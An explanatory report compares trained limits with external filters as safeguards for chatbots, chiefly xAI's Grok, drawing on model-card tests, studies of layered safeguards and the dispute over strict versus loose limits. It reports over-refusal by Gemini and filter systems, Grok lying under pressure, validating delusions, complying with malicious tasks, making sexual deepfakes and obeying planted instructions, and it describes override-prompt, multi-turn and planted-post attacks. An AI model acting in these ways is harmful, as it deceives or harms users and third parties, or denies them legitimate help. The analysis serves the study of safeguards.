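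A short instruction can also change how honest a model is. Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47% of the time in a test that pressured it to lie. When xAI added three sentences that included an instruction to answer truthfully, the rate fell to 21%. The system prompt xAI deployed did not contain such an instruction.

xAI's audit of Grok 4.20 showed that system prompts can also make a model less safe. An automated tool built detailed scenarios that pushed the model towards helping with misuse, and the table shows how often three versions of Grok complied. In "agentic" scenarios, the model carries out tasks with software tools.

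| Scenario | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Agentic | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| With an overriding system prompt | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, misuse in chat fell by more than half, but misuse under an overriding system prompt rose from 0.20 to 0.32. This fits xAI's explanation that Grok 4.20 follows instructions better. The last row appears from the table's layout to repeat the agentic scenarios with a new system prompt. If so, the override nearly doubled misuse by Grok 4.20, but made no difference to Grok 4 and did not increase misuse by Grok 4.1. However, xAI does not report testing its explanation directly or say how many scenarios it ran.

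Grok 4.20 never complied when xAI put a fixed set of jailbreaks into the system prompt. Evidently, a model can resist familiar jailbreaks and still follow a detailed instruction written for the situation. Developers can't simply train the model to give its system prompt less weight, because operators need it to follow useful instructions. xAI trained Grok 4 Fast to follow additional instructions only when they don't conflict with the safety policy.

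Ordinary users usually can't write the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) notes that the web version of Grok 4 did not accept custom system prompts. The 0.32 figure therefore mostly concerns what an operator could make the model do, on purpose or through a careless edit. Neither SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* nor the card for Grok 4.6 repeats this audit, so the public has no comparable figure for the newer models.

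### What an assigned personality changes

An operator can give a chatbot a personality by describing it in the system prompt, and very little text is enough to have an effect. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked three models the same questions about politics in general, using a neutral system prompt and versions with a sentence or two added. Some additions gave the model a religion. Others gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention that belief.

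The researchers then used a statistical test to detect the altered prompts from the answers alone. It was right in 95–100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of belief. It made no mistakes in a further 50 comparisons using Grok 4 and a real Grok system prompt. The test doesn't measure whether the changes made the answers harmful.

A chatbot with a rude personality can be abusive without breaking any trained limit. xAI's refusal policy is about crime and severe harm, so it may not cover insults at all, and the system prompt would then determine how nasty the chatbot is. SpaceX has warned investors that some Grok modes may be "more irreverent and harsher" than the standard version, according to Edser's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. The @grok account tolerates more stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the Grok app, according to Common Sense Media's *AI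 Risk Assessment* (2026). Different system prompts may be one reason, but the two services may also have used different model versions or filters.

Role-play also makes honesty harder to measure. SpaceXAI's honesty test for Grok 4.6 does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is sensible for fiction, but it makes the score a poor guide to how honest a chatbot with an assigned character will be.

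### Long conversations and hostile posts

A chatbot bases each answer partly on the earlier conversation, so a user can start with something harmless and move towards a forbidden subject in small steps. Each step seems reasonable given what the model has already said. In tests of Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI found that long attacks obtained forbidden help 1.0% of the time, compared with 0.04% for its standard set of jailbreaks. The two sets of attacks also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

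Long conversations can also go wrong when the user isn't trying to defeat the safeguards. Models tend to agree with users, which is known as sycophancy, and a user who keeps repeating a delusion may eventually get the model to confirm it. Edser reports that Musk partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on its over-eagerness to please. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.1 validated persistent delusions at a rate of 0.08 and Grok 4.20 at 0.02. xAI attributes the improvement to training against sycophancy, so this weakness at least seems to respond to training.

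In a public thread, the chatbot also reads posts by strangers. The system prompt, the thread and the user's question all reach the model as text, and it has to learn in training which parts carry authority. Grok 4.20's rate of 0.33 in the AgentDojo test of planted instructions was much worse than the 0.05 xAI had reported for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. Better instruction following might be responsible here as well, since a model that readily obeys its operator may also obey a planted post. But xAI makes that connection only for system prompts, and the two tests may have used different system prompts. The system prompt does seem to matter, because Grok 4 Fast scored 0.00 with xAI's protective instructions in place.

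### Strengths and weaknesses of trained limits

The main strength of a trained limit is that the model applies it while reading the whole conversation, so it can take account of a quotation, a joke or a medical reason for asking. A trained limit also needs no second system, so it still applies if an operator builds a new app and forgets to add a filter.

A trained model can also do more than withhold an answer. Grok fails SpaceXAI's self-harm test if it refuses without directing the user to help, so a filter that silently blocked the answer would always fail.

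Trained limits are slow to change because the developer has to prepare new examples, train the model, check for side effects and release the result. In an emergency, companies therefore often edit the system prompt instead, though a later edit can remove the fix. In July 2025, Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

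Trained limits are also difficult to inspect. Nobody can read them directly from the model's internal numbers, so developers ask the model thousands of questions and count the failures. Outsiders could use Kröger and Barkett's method to monitor a chatbot without access to its system prompt. However, the test would also flag harmless changes, and someone would still have to read the answers to find out what had changed.

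Each new version of a model can also change its limits. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 less than six weeks after Grok 4.6. The new version has a new base model, a revised reinforcement-learning process and new safeguards, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). A base model has not yet gone through post-training, so SpaceXAI had to train the limits into it again.

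Even an update within the same model family can strengthen some limits and weaken others. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the success rate of SpaceXAI's standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. But on StrongREJECT, a public test of harmful requests, the share that Grok answered rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Failures in the self-harm test also rose, from 0.50% to 0.84%, though this small difference could be due to chance, since SpaceXAI does not say how many conversations it tested.

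## Which works better, a filter or a trained model?

A fair comparison between a filter and a trained limit needs the same chatbot, the same test and the same definition of harmful. Otherwise a good filter may simply be beating a badly trained model. Two early studies nearly met these conditions, and in both a separate check did better than training.

### The early comparisons

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research trained a classifier to recognise offensive language and used it in two ways with a version of the chatbot BlenderBot. In the filtered version, the classifier checked both sides of the conversation. If it flagged a message, the software replaced the chatbot's reply with a change of subject, such as an offer to talk about Gary Numan.

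For the other version, the researchers ran the classifier on the chatbot's training conversations instead. Wherever it flagged a message, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, and then trained the chatbot on the altered conversations. The finished chatbot ran without the classifier.

The test used 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. Each version wrote the next reply, and three people judged it.

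| Version | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 55.0% |
| Safety trained in | 75.6% |
| Filter with the same classifier | 87.2% |
| Filter trained on attempts to provoke chatbots | 94.4% |
| The same filter plus a sensitive-topic filter | 96.6% |

The filter beat training by 21 conversations out of 180, too large a difference to be explained by chance. Better training data then improved the filter considerably. The topic filter added much less, and it made the chatbot change the subject more often in ordinary conversation, in 4.8% of its replies compared with 0.3% without the filter.

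Training had a similar side effect. On conversations from Reddit, the trained version changed the subject 66.1% of the time, although a separate classifier had flagged only 10.0% of the original chatbot's replies. The best filter also missed fairly obvious provocations. When asked for its least favourite country, the chatbot replied that it lived in the US and hated it there, and the filter let this through.

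The 2020 chatbot learned one evasive move by imitation, whereas current models learn from rewards and can give a partial answer, as in safe completion. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested an early form of reward training at Anthropic. They built a model that scores answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. One chatbot wrote 16 drafts of each answer and kept the one scored least harmful, which is close to how a filter works. Another learned from the scores during training and wrote a single answer.

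The researchers recruited 324 people to attack these chatbots and others without such protection, at three model sizes. Choosing among drafts was the hardest method to defeat at every size, but chatbots using it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Larger models did no better with this method, while the reward-trained models became harder to defeat as they grew. Results from a small chatbot in 2020 therefore don't reliably predict how a large one would perform today.

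The results of later comparisons differ by the kind of harm. In an automated test, the weapons filters that Sharma and colleagues built for Anthropic stopped most of the jailbreak attempts that the chatbot's own training had not. However, *MMAligner* (2026) tested ten external safeguards and five forms of safety training on harmful combinations of pictures and text, and found that the external safeguards generally performed poorly.

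Training can also make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) examined a training method that cut the success rate of attacks on a picture-and-text model from 58.1% to 2.8%, but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 30.7% to 71.7%.

Filters seem to have the clearest advantage when the danger is narrow and developers can generate many examples of it. Most harm on a social platform is broader, and much of it depends on context.

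### Which layer refuses harmless requests?

When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user usually can't tell whether the model or a filter refused it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, recorded the source of each refusal. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question, such as whether a request is harmful, with a probability. The researchers combined it with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model.

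The test used 720 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. The first set-up was the model alone. The second added an input filter that blocked requests scoring 0.5 or more. In the third, Jev blocked requests scoring 0.9 or more and let those below 0.3 through. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked it before release.

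| Set-up | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Input filter with selective output review | 5.6% | 4.0% |

With the input filter, the system refused 27 harmless requests. Jev caused 24 of these refusals and the model caused 3. With selective review, the total fell to 10: the output check caused 6, the model 3 and the input filter 1. One of the model's 3 was actually a good answer, about pineapples joining political parties, that a keyword search had mislabelled as a refusal.

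Almost all the over-refusal therefore came from the filter. But this model rarely refused anything and didn't refuse most of the harmful requests, so the filter's share could be very different with a carefully trained chatbot.

Selective review allowed some useful answers that the input filter had prevented. For example, the filter had blocked the question "What is suicide?", but the third set-up allowed a harmless answer to it. The output check was not very good at telling harmful answers from safe ones. It blocked 13 answers, of which one of the researchers judged 7 harmful and 6 safe. Jev received only the answer at this stage, without the request, which probably made the task harder.

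The choice of threshold mattered more than the extra check. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the simple input filter's threshold to 0.765, it refused 4.0% of harmless requests, the same share as selective review, and let through 4.6% of harmful ones, compared with 5.6% for selective review. When they also adjusted the thresholds for selective review, it let through 3.9%.

Even this small advantage may not be real, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same requests they tested on. When they instead chose thresholds on 60% of the requests and tested on the rest, the best selective policy reviewed no answers and performed exactly like the simple filter. Both refused 14.0% of the new harmless requests, although the researchers had tuned them to refuse no more than 10%.

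These figures count how often the system answered, which is not quite the same as how often it caused harm. In a sample of 40 answers the model alone gave to harmful requests, 6 were safe.

### Training a model to suit its filter

A developer who knows that a filter will check the model's answers can account for this in training, most obviously by penalising answers that the filter blocks. Ball and Haupt argue that this gives the model no reason to lower its answers' scores any further once they are slightly below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable.

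Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for answers that score far from the threshold on either side. The justification is a short theorem. Let *t* be the filter's score for an answer, with higher scores meaning more likely harm, and let *τ* be the threshold. The value of publishing an answer with that score is U₀(t), and the value of blocking it is U₁(t). Ball and Haupt make three assumptions:

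- U₀(t) never rises as the score rises, so publishing does not become more attractive for riskier answers.
- U₁(t) never falls as the score rises, so blocking does not become less attractive.
- The operator has set the threshold correctly, at the point where U₀(τ) = U₁(τ).

The value of the whole system is then U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}. By the theorem, U(t) is lowest when the score t equals the threshold τ, and it never decreases as t moves away from τ in either direction.

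For any score t below the threshold τ, U₁(t) ≤ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≤ U₀(t), so publishing is at least as good as blocking and is worth at least as much as it would be at the threshold. Above the threshold, the same argument works for blocking.

Suppose *t* is the true probability that an answer is harmful, and the platform cares only about deciding correctly. Publishing is right with probability 1 − *t*, and blocking is right with probability *t*. When *t* is 0.5, either choice is right half the time. When *t* is 0.05 or 0.95, the better choice is right 95% of the time.

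In training, each answer receives this reward:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here *u* is a usefulness score from a separate model, and 0.5 is the filter's threshold. An answer that the filter scores at 0.45 or 0.55 gets 0.05 from the second term, while one scored at 0.02 or 0.98 gets 0.48. A blatantly harmful answer therefore gets as much from this term as a plainly safe one, on the assumption that the filter will catch it, which is reasonable only while the filter is on.

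Ball and Haupt trained four open models with 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. They used Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the combined system's output for harmfulness from 0 to 3 and for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A blocked answer received the lowest score on both scales. The filter was running both before and after training, so the table shows what training added to it. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

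| Model | Harmfulness, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 |

Training moved scores away from the threshold. On jailbreak attempts, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%. The model's helpfulness on plainly harmful questions fell from 2.87 to 2.69, a loss that doesn't show up in the averages. Many platforms would happily accept that loss.

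It is much less clear that the boundary term caused the improvement. When Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B on the usefulness score *u* alone, its harmfulness fell to 0.03, slightly lower than with Boundary Guidance. Adding the boundary term clearly helped only Gemma-2-9B, whose harmfulness was 0.04 with the term and 0.11 without it. Ball and Haupt also did not train a model simply to avoid being filtered, so their experiment does not directly test the plausible claim that such training pushes answers towards the threshold.

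Dropping *u* and rewarding only distance from the threshold worked well for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything. A weak filter caused a similar problem. Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 when its reward came only from the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma.

Another variant rewarded the model for writing more obviously harmful answers to harmful requests, so that the filter could catch them more easily. The filter blocked far more answers but still missed some of the newly explicit ones, and Qwen2.5-14B's harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

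All four models are small by current standards, and each result comes from a single training run. Answers were limited to 96 tokens, which is closer to a public reply than to a long private chat. The helpfulness results also depend on the AI judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the models trained without *u* still scored as less harmful, but only Qwen2.5-14B scored as more helpful.

The theorem also depends on higher scores meaning more danger. If a filter is confidently wrong about some kind of abuse, Boundary Guidance could teach the model to produce more of it.

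### When both safeguards miss the same thing

Engineers use the term defence in depth for several protections that back each other up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, which relies on surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable plants. A chatbot with both a trained limit and a filter uses the same principle, but the benefit depends on whether the two fail on different requests.

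Suppose a platform receives a million harmful requests and the model answers 2% of them, or 20,000. If the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and its misses are independent of the model's, 1,000 get past both, or 0.1% of the total. But the requests that get past the model may also be unusually hard for the filter to catch. If it misses 40% of those, 8,000 get past both, or 0.8%.

The filter could have the same overall miss rate of 5% in both cases. A platform that tested its model and filter separately and multiplied their failure rates would expect 1,000 failures and get 8,000. The filter would still be worth having, because it would stop the model's other 12,000 failures.

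Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that check the same input:

share that escapes = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the invented example, p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.05, and a correlation of about 0.23 raises the share that gets past both from 0.1% to 0.8%. When both miss rates are low, even a modest correlation can account for most of the failures.

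Real filters and models may share more failures than those in the example. In Karne's test of request filters, even the best guard model missed 45% of the harmful requests that Gemma answered.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak trained limits. They attacked each safeguard with software that adapted to it, and attacks on different safeguards tended to succeed on the same harmful tasks. But two separate attacks on the model with no safeguard overlapped in the same way, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Much of the overlap seems to arise because some harmful answers are easier to get out of the model, whatever safeguard is used.

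Testing the safeguards one at a time made the whole system look better than it was. In every meaningful comparison, more attacks got through than the separate results had suggested. The system also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. One safeguard can change what the next one receives, so it is hard to predict from separate tests how they will work together.

In one series of attacks, a guard model reduced the success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no detectable difference. A second type of attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time. A platform would be better off with one good filter and frequent testing than with many weak filters, each adding its own wrongful refusals.

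### Dividing the work between them

A filter is usually quicker to update than a trained model. Xu and colleagues point out that an improved classifier can be used with an existing chatbot without retraining the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes guard models that read a written policy for each check, so an operator can change the rules even more quickly by editing the text. If a new insult starts spreading on a platform, the operator can add it to the filter's policy that day and train it into the chatbot later.

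A guard model that works directly from a written policy is flexible, but OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate. A platform might therefore start with a written policy and build a dedicated classifier once it has collected enough examples.

Training takes more computing at the start, while a filter adds computing to every answer. In an extreme case from the 2022 Anthropic study, one chatbot wrote 16 drafts for every answer and the other wrote one. OpenAI reports spending as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning in some recent launches. Part of that may be temporary, because OpenAI often begins with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

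A slow filter also delays the answer. OpenAI reduces the delay with a cascade of faster and slower checks. In some cases it runs the slower check while the user is reading, and intervenes if it finds a problem. That is tolerable for most subjects in a private chat with an adult. It makes little sense for a public reply, because other people may copy the post before the check finishes, and nobody in the thread would mind waiting another second.

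Trained models are better than filters at explaining themselves to users, because a model can say why it left out certain details. A filter can help produce a better response if its verdict includes the type of harm, and OpenAI uses such verdicts to decide how its systems should respond. gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning for developers to review, so an operator would still need to give users a shorter explanation.

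The last problem is that both safeguards often follow the same policy. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on its safety policies and also uses its policies to filter what those models write. This helps keep the chatbot from offering help that the filter then blocks, which would frustrate users. But if the policy leaves out a kind of abuse, neither safeguard will be designed to catch it. Xu and colleagues' trained chatbot had a similar weakness because it learned from the same classifier that served as the filter, including the classifier's mistakes. Using different training examples for the model and the filter could reduce these shared errors, but it would not fix a gap in the policy.

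## Why do platforms choose strict or loose safeguards?

Company staff write the policy that guides both the model and the filter, and they cannot determine by testing what it should contain. In the earlier example of a filter with three thresholds, the middle threshold is better than the high one only if publishing a harmful reply is at least 30 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The companies that run chatbots, their users and the people shown in the pictures disagree about that number, partly because the two kinds of mistake harm different people.

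### xAI's case for looser limits

xAI's stated policy is that Grok should refuse requests showing a clear intent to break the law and answer the rest, including controversial ones. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI calls its safeguards "high-precision and non-intrusive" and says it does not restrict any legitimate use. The Grok 4.6 card also aims to preserve legitimate uses, and both cards describe system prompts that discourage Grok from refusing "benign or hypothetical discussions". The case for this policy is that most people who ask about drugs, weapons or extremism are curious, worried or writing something.

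Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Grok's operating principle for images was to obey the laws of each country or state, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Under that principle, legislators decide how strict the safeguards are instead of the company. It also means that a woman is protected from some users and not from others, depending on where those users live.

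xAI's own tests show that Grok does not always follow the policy. In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 refused almost every request that broke xAI's rules. But on AgentHarm, a test in which the model is asked to carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, xAI reports a violation rate of 0.30 without any jailbreak. A policy of refusing only clear criminal intent should cover all of these tasks, so the problem here is enforcement and not the looseness of the policy. xAI said it would explore further measures, such as monitoring in real time.

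SpaceXAI also blocks some legitimate use. One of its biology tests contains questions it describes as non-malicious but potentially useful to someone developing a weapon. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 refused 83.3% of the most severe ones and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7%. Those refusals are easy to defend, but they show that the company turns honest people away when the possible harm is great enough, so its disagreement with stricter companies is about which harms are that serious.

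The claim to be non-intrusive is hard to check. SpaceXAI says it used harmless requests to guard against over-refusal, but its cards give a refusal rate for harmless requests only in cybersecurity. They give no such rate for politics, sex or crime fiction, the subjects people usually have in mind when they call a chatbot censored.

### Should a few companies decide what a chatbot may say?

Musk has described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and its rivals as "woke". The free-expression argument for loose safeguards doesn't depend on agreeing with him about the rivals. A handful of companies make the chatbots that most people use. If they all train their models to avoid the same subject, many people lose a way to ask about it because of a rule they never voted on. Refusals are also harder for the public to see and complain about than harmful answers.

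A company that loosens its chatbot's limits still has power over the answers, because it chooses the training data and the system prompt. In July 2025, Grok 4 was looking up Musk's views before giving its opinion. SpaceXAI later tested whether Grok 4.5 favoured one side of contentious questions or gave opinions where it should have stayed neutral, and reported a bias rate of 20.4%. For anyone worried about a few firms shaping public debate, this influence is at least as much a concern as refusals.

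The strength of the argument also depends on the output. It is strong when an adult asks in private for the best case against immigration, but very weak when a user asks for a fake nude of a classmate. Refusing that request suppresses no opinion, and the classmate may well stop posting if the picture spreads. Satire of politicians falls in between.

### "Spicy" modes and complaints of censorship

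xAI has also made looseness a selling point. Before its share listing, SpaceX told investors about a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, which it said were "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", as Edser reports. Spicy mode makes sexual images and videos, and Unhinged is a combative personality, according to Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now*. xAI restricts the features by age and has since added safeguards and paywalls.

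Some customers want even fewer limits. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds 873 consumer complaints that mention Grok. It released 153 of them to Novak (2026), who describes them in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*. The title comes from a Texan who wanted to make explicit deepfakes. A subscriber in Minnesota complained that nearly every video request was suddenly "getting moderated", including requests and pictures that had worked weeks earlier. A user in New Jersey, who had been writing fiction with Grok since December, said it now refused to write a kidnapping scene and "aggressively lectures the user on morality".

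The New Jersey complaint best supports the case against strictness, because kidnappings are common in thrillers and xAI says it wants to allow hypothetical discussion. The lecture suggests that a trained limit or the system prompt was responsible, while the Minnesota complaint sounds more like a filter whose threshold had changed. Neither user could tell which mechanism was responsible, and neither seems to have been warned.

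These complaints show that some users feel cheated when a company tightens a product after they have paid for the loose version, but they do not show how often Grok over-refuses. People who complain to a regulator are not typical users, the FTC released fewer than a fifth of the complaints, and Gizmodo could not verify them. Many concerned cancelling a subscription or reduced usage. Others described the opposite of over-refusal, including one alleging that Grok had produced disturbing images nobody had asked for, one of them of a child being harmed. xAI did not respond to Novak's questions.

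### The case for stricter limits

Unlike an adult who chooses a rude chatbot, a person whose photograph a stranger uploads has not agreed to anything. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI and the law, made this point to PBS after Grok's image scandal of January 2026. She said in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that people can be targets even if they have no account on X or Grok, because others can post pictures of them or their children.

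Attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to xAI that the ability to make non-consensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to LegalReader. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, argued that companies must prevent predictable misuse before they launch a product. "You shouldn't wait for a car crash to put up guardrails," he said in a statement from his office. The coalition also wanted every X user to be able to stop Grok from editing their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*). Such a setting would be worth having, but it would not protect the people Pfefferkorn describes, who have no X account.

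X has put the responsibility on users instead. Its safety team announced that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it (Salvaggio, *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco*, 2026). In July 2026 xAI went further and sued a user whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images (Clubic, *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice*, 2026). The main attraction of punishing offenders is that it leaves the tool open to everyone else. But punishment comes only after the image has been made, and it depends on finding the person who asked for it. It works best alongside a safeguard that stops the easy cases.

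Microsoft is prepared to have its models leave work undone, whereas SpaceXAI treats an unnecessary refusal as a defect to engineer away. Microsoft released its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control and guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes a core philosophy that puts people first. The draft bans some actions outright, and Microsoft asked for feedback on it, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). THE Journal reported in September 2026 that a model would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

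The code is limited evidence of strictness. It is a draft, Microsoft has not yet trained a model on it, and its best-known provisions are about human control of powerful systems, which has little to do with insults or fake nudes. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code also binds only the models Microsoft makes, not those it hosts for other companies. Microsoft's cloud service has hosted Grok models since 2025.

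Microsoft has refused to build erotic chatbots. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Says No to 'Sexy Chatbots'* presents this as choosing principles over popularity, and predicts that some users will go elsewhere. But the refusal may also be good for business, because Microsoft sells a lot of software to employers, who are unlikely to want an erotic chatbot in the office.

Advertisers give social platforms another reason to be careful. IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising on X in November 2023, after a report that ads were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts and after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. Advertisers would probably object at least as much if X's own chatbot wrote such posts. Subscribers, however, pay for a chatbot's output rather than to appear beside it, so a platform that moves from advertising towards paid chatbots has less commercial reason to be strict.

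Loose safeguards can create legal costs for a platform even if they don't reduce its advertising revenue. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April 2026. The company has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

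### What strictness costs

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Users had asked for historical scenes and received racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests.

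Only the second fault was over-refusal. The first came from a well-meant adjustment that Gemini applied without regard to context, and a stricter or looser filter for harmful images would not have fixed it. Google then blocked Gemini from generating any images of people for about six months, including harmless ones such as a nurse or a family at dinner. When the feature returned in August 2024, Google kept narrower bans, including one on photorealistic images of identifiable people.

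Chinese chatbots are a more serious warning because the state decides what counts as harmful. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's chatbot saw answers on political subjects appear and then vanish. Zeyi Yang of Wired asked it how the authorities treat Chinese journalists who report on sensitive topics. It wrote most of a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention, but then the text was replaced by a message suggesting mathematics or coding instead.

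An output filter behaves this way when it checks an answer as the user reads it. Yang also ran DeepSeek's R1 model outside the company's app to separate the filter's effects from the model's. The deletions stopped, but some evasive and pro-government answers remained. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined the model more systematically, using a large set of political questions that R1 refuses and other models answer. Those refusals had to come from training because the model was tested outside the app.

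Because DeepSeek had published R1 for anyone to download, others could change it. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer politically censored questions. Most users of DeepSeek's own app had no comparable way to avoid the censorship, but they at least saw the answer disappear and knew it had been censored. A model trained to give smooth, evasive answers provides no such warning, so hiding political censorship in training may do more damage to public understanding than a crude filter does.

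The same methods can block CSAM or a question about Tiananmen Square. That is a good reason to demand that companies publish their policies, particularly on political subjects, but not a good reason to leave fake nudes unfiltered.

### Engagement, competition and safety staff

Companies rarely say they loosened a safeguard to gain users, so the evidence on motives comes mainly from former employees and court papers. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people said Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. The reporters also obtained instructions for Grok's companion characters, one of which was to revive a stalling conversation with "a fun question or a random story".

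xAI's approach to training changed in the same period. The company had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that rule had changed, according to two people, and one worker on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Tightening a filter later would not undo that training.

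Grok was also behind, ranking dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps before it entered the top ten in January 2026. The Independent put it sixth in the US in early February. Average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. The image scandal was in the news throughout those weeks and did not stop Grok from growing. These figures can't show that loose limits caused the growth, because Musk was also promoting a new model, and downloads don't show what people wanted from the app or whether they kept using it.

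Other companies face the same pressure. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told the Post that AI companies are trying to prove that their user bases are growing and that people will pay. Meta's internal chatbot rules, which leaked in 2025, were permissive enough to cause another scandal.

Two people told the Post that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Vergnolle compares xAI's team size with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year, or roughly 30 million per team member. This ratio is a little misleading because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, X had separate safety teams for the platform, and software does most of the checking.

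Two people said that X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and struggled to find out which xAI team to tell. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December 2025, the same month xAI built its image-editing tools into X. xAI advertised new safety jobs after the scandal. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's requests for comment.

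In lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon accuse SpaceX and X Corp. of deliberately choosing weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report. Virginia alleges that the companies saw a market opportunity in sexualised images of real people, including children. The complaints cite safety instructions to presume good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" means a minor.

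No court has ruled on these claims. If the quotations are accurate, they show how xAI's general principle of presuming good faith can go wrong. The presumption is reasonable when somebody asks how a crime works, but reckless when the request is for a sexual image and the only doubt is whether the person in it is a child. Musk responded to the scandal in January by saying that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that the company immediately fixes any bug that "adversarial hacking" of prompts exposes.

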